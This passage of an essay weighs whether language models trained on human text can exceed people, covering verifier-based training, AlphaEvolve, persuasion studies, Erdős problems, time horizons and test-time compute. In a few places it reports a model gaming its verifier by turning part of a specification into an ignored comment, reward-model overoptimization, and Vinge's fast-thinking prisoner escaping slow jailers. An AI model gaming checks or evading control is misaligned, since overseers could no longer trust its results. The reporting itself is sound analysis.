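The model must also be rewarded for writing useful problems. Zhao and colleagues gave each problem a reward of 1 − s, where s was the share of attempts that solved it, but gave no reward if every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight therefore received 0.875. As the model improved, old problems became too easy to receive a high reward, so it had to write harder ones. The difficulty of the programming problems thus rose with the model's skill, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent grew stronger as it did.

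Zhao and colleagues reported that models trained this way did better overall on tests of mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had chosen. "Zero" refers only to this stage, since the models were first pretrained on human text. The problems that are hard but possible for a model also may not be the ones that matter outside training. *ReSyn* (2026) widens the supply of problems by generating many synthetic environments, in which each question comes with its own verifier.

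### Searching without retraining

A verifier can also help a model find something new without changing the model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, starts with a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the code, the scorer runs each new version, and a database keeps the promising ones. Later prompts include some of these versions, so the models build on the best code found so far.

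AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1% by speeding up part of the training software.

If, as DeepMind reported, nobody had found the 48-step method before, it can't have been copied from the training text. A defender of step 2 could say that the models only suggested human-like edits and that the improvement came from the scorer. That may be a fair description, but it concedes the conclusion, because step 5 concerns what AI systems can do by any means, and this system used ordinary suggestions and a strict test to produce something better than people had managed.

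This kind of search works best when many small improvements lead to a large one. If the score stays at zero until a candidate contains the whole idea, the search has no partial improvements to build on. GRPO has the same problem when all eight answers are wrong. AlphaEvolve's results on open mathematics problems are part of the wider record of language model discoveries.

### The case for experience

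In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton drew on such systems to argue that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions, over long periods, with rewards from the world instead of from people's opinions of its answers. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.

Silver and Sutton argue, in part, that a system that learns to reason from people inherits the beliefs of their time. Such a system might have explained physical events by spirits 5,000 years ago, and would have used Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. To get past those beliefs, it has to make predictions and find out that they are wrong. Lerchner has a similar doubt about a model trained only on science from before Newton, but Silver and Sutton treat the problem as a reason to add experience.

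They also object to rewards based on human judgement. If an expert scores a plan without seeing it carried out, the system can't learn that a plan the expert dislikes would have worked better. Their example of a system that learns without such rewards is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and produced another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

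AlphaProof is a favorable case because its proof checker gives fast, exact feedback. An AI tutor that learned from exam results would wait months for them, and they would also depend on the student's sleep, parents and school. It would therefore need a great many students to learn which of its explanations helped. Yue and colleagues have doubts about current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but they see repeated interaction with an environment as a promising way for models to gain experience that pretraining didn't supply.

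### Where the verifiers run out

Fields differ both in whether anything can check an answer and in what the check leaves out.

| Field | What checks an answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | The rules of the game | Nothing that matters within the game |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the theorem is interesting, or states what people meant |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | The known answer | Wrong reasoning that reaches the right number |
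| Programming | Tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Biology and materials science | Experiments | Rare or long-term effects |
| History, strategy, choosing research questions | Usually only someone's judgement | Anything the judge doesn't notice |

In fields like the last, developers often use a second model as a judge. Some give the judge a rubric, a list of specific points a good answer should cover. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical advice, has more than 48,000 such points, written by 262 doctors. Researchers have since used similar rubrics as rewards in training. A rubric makes the judge more consistent, but the judge can only reward what the rubric's writers thought of, so a model trained on doctors' rubrics gets better at what doctors already know to look for.

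A judge is also a model with weaknesses, and training tends to find them. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large model as a stand-in for people's real preferences, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained language models to please the smaller judges. The judges' scores kept rising, but the real score rose and then fell. It roughly followed

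R = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from where it started (it is the square root of the divergence introduced earlier), and α and β depend on the judge. The real score peaks when ln d = α/β − 1. Larger judges could take more training before the score turned down.

Exact verifiers don't rule out reward hacking, in which a model gets a reward without doing the intended task. *ANCORA* (2026) describes a model that had to write programs and prove that they met a specification. It learned to turn part of the specification into a comment, which the verifying software ignores, so that it had less to prove. The researchers added a stricter check that restored the specification before each test, and the model kept improving without the trick. The Dafny model also showed signs of over-optimization late in its run, when it continued to get better on its training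 problems but not on held-out ones.

A small flaw in a verifier becomes serious on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, which does little harm. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong, and training mostly teaches it to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A verifier that works well on familiar problems can therefore fail on problems beyond human ability, where people are also least able to notice the failure.

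Real experiments are harder to game than a judge, but much slower. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second for three days. At one experiment a day, a laboratory would need more than 13,000 years to do as many. A pretrained model wouldn't begin with random guesses, so it might need far fewer, and simulations can replace some experiments where scientists understand the physics well. In most of biology they don't, and a simulation built on a mistaken theory would reward a model for agreeing with the mistake.

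## Where do language models exceed people, and where do they fall short?

Researchers can also test the imitation argument by comparing models with people. LLMs now beat skilled people at persuasion by text, and they have settled open mathematical questions. But they still fail at most of the hard open problems they try, and they don't learn from their work the way an employee does.

### Passing for a person

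Even if the imitation argument is correct, a model might converse as well as people do. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of roughly this ability. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then has to pick the person.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the Turing test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator had five minutes to talk to a person and a machine on a split screen. The results cover 1,023 games.

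| Machine | How often the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang and mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models, so the top two rows show results for well-chosen combinations of prompt and model.

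A perfect copy of the human players would win 50% of its games, because the interrogator could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so in a sense it exceeded people at seeming human. But this is weak evidence about its intelligence, because interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a player was human, so a machine far more intelligent than people would fail Turing's test unless it hid its intelligence. GPT-4.5's persona prompt described it as having little knowledge of the world.

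### Winning people over

Persuasion is a better test, because it has a measurable result and some people are very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

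AI shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

Forty-three debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

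Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages did close the gap. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. So the AI matched the best human persuaders in the study when it wrote at their pace, and beat them when it wrote more. Writing more is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the AI understood the issues better.

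Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed professional fundraisers in an experiment where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

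### Mathematics with known answers

In mathematics, writing more claims faster doesn't earn a higher score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still challenging for AI in mid-2024. In July 2025, Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Later that year, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 non-public problems (13%) in each of two runs. Together, the two runs solved eight different problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

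Epoch later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

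One reason for caution is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. The larger limitation for the imitation argument is that somebody had to know the answer to every problem to grade it. A perfect score would mean that a model can match specialists in many branches of mathematics at once, which no single mathematician can do. Only problems without known answers can show whether it surpasses those specialists.

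### Mathematics nobody had done

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of mathematical problems, many of which are still open. One is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture, using ideas from algebraic number theory that seemed to have little to do with the problem. The number theorist Arul Shankar said the proof showed that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas".

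A single success doesn't show how often to expect another. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, selected 68 open ones that he considered important and difficult (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Epoch gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours of working time per problem (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

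A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Astra's two solutions took about 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different software, which raised Astra's total to five and the total cost to over $220,000.

One of the three extra problems concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts.

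The Lean requirement makes the benchmark harder than the mathematics alone. The disproof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that was only cited in the 18-page version. Astra's score of 3% therefore probably understates how many of these problems it could solve on paper. Astra still failed at most of the problems, even with extra attempts.

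### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

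The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that, even for open problems, the prompt given to the model included the instruction "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". A base model would probably respond with a flawed proof or a joke, but this model sometimes wrote a valid proof. This suggests that post-training can bring out ability that prompting a base model wouldn't.

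Some of the proofs were invalid. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

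All 68 of Bloom's Erdős problems were open in August. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of them as solved by 29 October, whether by people or by AI. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

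Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, addresses the right problem, but said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

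Defenders of the imitation argument can point out that this proof extends techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He thinks a solution to the other half of the problem, which lacks such groundwork, is still far off. Similarly, Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

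The models may mostly combine and extend human methods, as mathematicians mostly do too. A proof that people had failed to find for 40 years is new even if its techniques are old. If step 2 means that no model trained on human text can settle a question that people haven't, these results refute it. A narrower version, that models can't invent a new approach from nothing, is harder to test because experts disagree about what counts as a new approach.

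The manuscripts are much weaker as writing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Oddly, systems trained to imitate human writing can find a proof but can't explain it as well as a good mathematician.

### Do small errors add up?

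Some critics expect LLMs to fail at long tasks however well they do on short ones. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in talks in 2023 that an LLM's errors accumulate because it writes one token at a time. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the chance of getting through n steps without an error is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

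The formula treats every error as fatal. Suppose instead that a model notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any damage. Then

P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If the model catches 90% of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is then 37%, so it can work ten times as long with the same chance of success. Models are unreliable at spotting their own errors without outside help, but many long tasks provide that help. When Astra worked for 15 hours on an Erdős problem, it could use Lean to find broken steps and try again. A Lean proof of a million lines would have been practically impossible if every error had been fatal.

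METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

The philosopher Toby Ord showed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that METR's earlier data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon, the task length it can complete 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). METR had measured these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about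 a quarter, so the formula describes a single model fairly well. But LeCun's conclusion also requires e to stay high, and it has fallen quickly. By this formula, GPT-4 had about an 18% chance of failing in each minute of human work, while Mythos Preview had less than 0.1%.

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. In March 2026, it corrected its statistical method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Most of the tasks involve software and have results that are easy to score, unlike much office work. The human times used to measure task length also depend on who does the work. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in its own code. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for two days. The model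 would also fail about half the tasks of that length, so someone would still need to check its work.

### What a child sees

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves, at 20 megabytes a second. That is some 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large language model at the time.

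Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, since one moment of vision is almost identical to the next. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still become mathematicians. Many leading models also train on images. LeCun's point is more convincing for physical skills. A book can explain how to ride a bicycle, but readers still fall off the first time they try. The tests in persuasion and mathematics didn't measure physical skills, so their results don't refute his point.

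### A goal and a world to act in

Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs have a more basic problem than missing data, because they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what would happen. In his view, intelligence means achieving goals in the world, and predicting the next token doesn't count as such a goal because it changes nothing outside the model. An imitator also has no ground truth, since nothing in pretraining corrects it when the world turns out differently from what it said.

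This is a fair description of a base model, but one could object that RLVR gives a model both a goal and a result. Patel made a similar point, citing models that had learned to solve competition mathematics. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves, which takes experience.

The evidence since then partly supports both of them. In the persuasion experiments, models given a goal only in the prompt pursued it through a whole conversation and changed how much real money people gave. So a system that began as an imitator can act on a goal and affect the world. But the most impressive results have come in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and nobody has to run an experiment, as someone who shares Sutton's view would expect.

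### How quickly can it learn something new?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that tests like FrontierMath measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. A chess program can be unbeatable and still have almost no intelligence in this sense, because it can't learn anything else.

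LLMs do poorly by this standard. A person who takes in 20,000 words a day reaches about 146 million words in 20 years. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 200,000 times as much text.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure learning directly. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a system plays small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. It has to find out what the controls do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

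| Date in 2026 | Model | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own test | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working text during a long task. The two September scores come from the same day, so the difference between them is not progress over time.

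For predicting what AI systems will do, the score of the whole system matters more than the score of the model alone. A critic could credit 37 of the system's points to OpenAI's engineers, who designed the memory features, but people keep notes too, and their scores aren't reduced for it. Neither score is conclusive for Chollet's question, because his definition also counts the experience a system had before the test. Astra may learn a new game as efficiently as a person does, but only after training on far more data than any person could take in. ARC Prize has said it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

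Still, in March a score of 0.50% was evidence that LLMs couldn't learn unfamiliar games, and within six months that evidence was out of date.

### Starting from scratch every time

Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can learn within a conversation, because everything in the conversation affects its next token, but this doesn't change its parameters. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, sending them away, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. The last student won't play well, however good the notes are.

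In the Erdős attempts, Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its tries, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, but it began the sixth with the same parameters as the first. A mathematician who had just solved the problem would have remembered the answer and might have used the method on something else.

The best reply is that written notes can substitute for much of what a model would learn from experience. Software can save a model's notes in files and give them back later, and Epoch's agent had this kind of memory during each attempt. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggests that handling notes better can make a large difference. Developers can also train the next model on records of what earlier ones did, so a family of models can learn from experience even if no single model does.

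But the ARC-AGI-3 games are short, and notes are a poor substitute for practice when a skill is hard to put into words. Simply continuing to train a released model on new material can make it worse at things it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. None of the results here show a model getting steadily better at one job over months, as a new employee usually does.

### Field by field

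| Task | Compared with people | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems in mathematics | Exceeds the best people on some problems | Fails at most of those it tries |
| Persuasion by text at full speed | Exceeds the elite debaters tested | Effects mostly fade within months |
| Persuasion by text at human speed | Matches elite debaters | Tested only on strangers in paid studies |
| Research mathematics with known answers | Matches specialists, in more areas than any one of them covers | Some problems were available to OpenAI |
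| Seeming human for five minutes | Exceeds the ordinary people tested | Depends heavily on the prompt |
| Learning unfamiliar games | Matches people with one harness, falls short with the other | Took far more training data |
| Explaining new proofs | Falls short of good mathematicians | Quality varies a lot between manuscripts |
| Getting better at a job over months | Falls short of ordinary employees | Notes and retraining help somewhat |

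The same technology ranks above world champions in one row of the table and below a new employee in another, so a single "human level" is a poor guide to what LLMs can do. The table also omits much of the work that a takeoff would require. An Erdős problem is a precise question that someone else has chosen, but an engineer designing a better chip has to decide which question to ask and may wait months to learn whether it was the right one.

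## Does faster hardware make a model smarter or only quicker?

A faster chip can change a model's answers if the chip's owner uses the extra speed to let the model think for longer, run more copies of it, or train a better one. Step 4 of the imitation argument, that a faster chip gives the same answers sooner, is true if the owner only uses the chip to finish the same work earlier.

### Speed, numbers and quality

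In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far exceed ours. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, so it is best at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. The summary compares the three kinds to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones.

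According to step 4, an LLM can gain speed but not quality. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman" and thought that strong superhumanity would take more than extra speed.

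Vinge's dog example supports step 4 less than it seems to. He added that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He also thought a weakly superhuman mind could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's planning takes about half a minute of the jailers' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could find a way to get free over a period of years by the prisoner's clock.

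Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but he argued that each could eventually lead to the others. A speed superintelligence could use its extra centuries of thinking time to design a quality superintelligence, but speeding up a dog's mind would not enable it to do the same.

### Four uses for a better chip

Suppose a company's computing power rises tenfold. It could use the extra power to:

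- run the same model ten times faster, which gives the same essay in a tenth of the time
- run ten copies at once, which gives ten essays, or one long report in ten parts
- let the model think ten times longer about each question, which gives a different essay in the same time
- train a larger model, or train one for longer, which changes the probabilities behind every token.

Only running the same model faster fits step 4 exactly, and models already run fast. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a test in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ran at 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips and finished its task 20 times faster. That is roughly 450 times the speed of human speech, which is about 150 words a minute. The article describes it as plausible that, with enough money and optimisation, hardware could generate large programs in milliseconds.

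A model performs a long series of operations for every token, so the speed of one operation is a poor guide to how fast it thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls the comparison between a chip's clock speed and the firing rate of synapses sloppy for a similar reason. Some estimates of AI's speed are much higher because they compare electronic components with neurons. Bostrom's figure for components is ten million times faster.

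Training a better model is the clearest exception to step 4, but the gains are gradual. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, training Chinchilla with ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger network and more text, would lower its loss from about 0.25 nats above the loss floor to about 0.17.

### How longer thinking changes the answer

Step 4 also includes the claim that speed doesn't change the probabilities behind each token. This is true as long as the preceding text stays the same, but when a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning becomes part of that text.

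Suppose a user asks for 1,009 × 2,003. If the model has to answer immediately, it must work out the first digit in a single pass through its layers. If it can write first, it can calculate 1,000 × 2,003 = 2,003,000 and 9 × 2,003 = 18,027, then add them to get 2,021,027. Each of these steps is easier than the full multiplication. A network with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of sequential computation on one token. Over 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can do as many as 100,000, because it can use what it wrote earlier.

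Faster hardware can give a better answer in the same waiting time, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In one minute, a model can write 4,500 tokens of reasoning at 75 tokens a second, or 90,000 at 1,500 tokens a second. The survey also cites evidence that a small model that uses its thinking time well can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning problems, though it adds that the gains depend on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers.

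### Where the curves flatten

Researchers measure this by plotting accuracy against inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The curves usually rise quickly at first and then flatten. In *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025), a test of definite integrals, Kimi-K1.5's accuracy peaked about 20% of the way along the graph's token axis, while DeepSeek-R1's was still improving slightly past 80%.

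In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two 32-billion-parameter models could reason about 60 AIME problems. They cut off the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and added the word "Wait" if a model tried to finish early. The better model's accuracy rose from about 28% with 500 tokens to 47% with 4,000 and 56% with 12,000, then fell to 55% with 16,000. On a different set of problems, extra reasoning stopped helping after 1,000 to 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and after about 8,000 for the hardest.

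The exact percentages are doubtful. If each model answered 60 problems once at each budget, every score should be a multiple of one sixtieth, but none of the reported scores is. The general pattern is more believable because other work has found it too. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also used "Wait" to make models keep thinking, and found that accuracy fell as the minimum amount of thinking rose and that several separate lines of reasoning did better than one long one.

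Forcing a model to continue after it has finished may cause some of the harm. Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline when a model wrote long answers without being forced to, but models tend to write more about harder problems, so the difficulty of the problems could explain that decline.

Newer models can use far more thinking than this. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of up to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. They could submit up to 999 answers, and software summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. The last column below shows each average gain divided by the size of the increase, which makes the tests easier to compare.

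| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
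| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when the budget ran out. On HealthBench, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

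Even where more thinking helps, a tenfold increase adds only 6.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, so hardware 100 times better would add about 13. That assumes scores keep rising, but when the models weren't told whether their answers were right, five of the six models' scores leveled off before five million tokens.

Better models also got more out of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off at smaller token budgets, while most of the later models kept improving up to larger ones. Newer models also solved harder problems. This is a mild version of Vinge's point about the dog, since extra time helps a more capable mind more.

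### Many attempts and nobody to judge them

A company can also use computation to have a model attempt a question many times and then choose one answer. The chance that at least one attempt is right, called coverage or pass@k, keeps rising with the number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which coverage grew roughly as a power of the number of attempts in mathematics, programming and formal proofs. But a user usually wants a single answer, and the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote or learned judges levelled off well below coverage.

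*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why. Coverage is limited only by what the model can produce, but a vote returns the model's most common answer, even when that answer is a mistake, like the tempting blunder in chess.

Taking a majority vote among more attempts can raise a model's score at first and then lower it. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 90% of the time. On hard questions, it gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. If a test has equal numbers of both, one attempt at each question scores 67.5%. A vote among five attempts scores about 70%, because it removes most of the errors on easy questions. A vote among 101 attempts scores only about 58%, and a very large vote scores 50%, because it gets every hard question wrong. Yet with only five attempts, at least one is right on about 97% of the questions.

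*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows formally that more attempts don't make the right answer easier to recognise. To recognise it, the system needs a verifier or a learned reviewer with information relevant to the task.

Tests by McFadyen and colleagues show how much feedback can matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the lower figure is generous, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was right, whether or not the model knew which one. When only the first or the last submission counted, scores fell on most of the tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small trial, though, using a language model to pick the best submission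 recovered much of the loss on some tests.

Copies can also divide up the work instead of all attempting the same question, which helps if the work splits cleanly. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a person who ran ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also spend time communicating. Their main advantage over one fast mind is that members know different things and try different approaches, but copies of a single model differ less in these ways.

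The history of science suggests that adding researchers may not increase discoveries in proportion. In the discussion below that summary, one commenter claimed that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking perfectly clean layers and then destroying the surface beneath them. On either explanation, a million more researchers would produce much less than a million times the discoveries.

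### Would speed alone be enough?

An LLM might not need to become more intelligent than people to lead to superintelligence. A commenter on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* asked readers to imagine clever, immortal people who think 10,000 times faster than we do, copy themselves at will, and share everything that any of them learns. Another comment there argued that such minds could discover AI designs within months that we would otherwise reach only in the distant future. Predictions based on how today's LLMs scale would then no longer apply.

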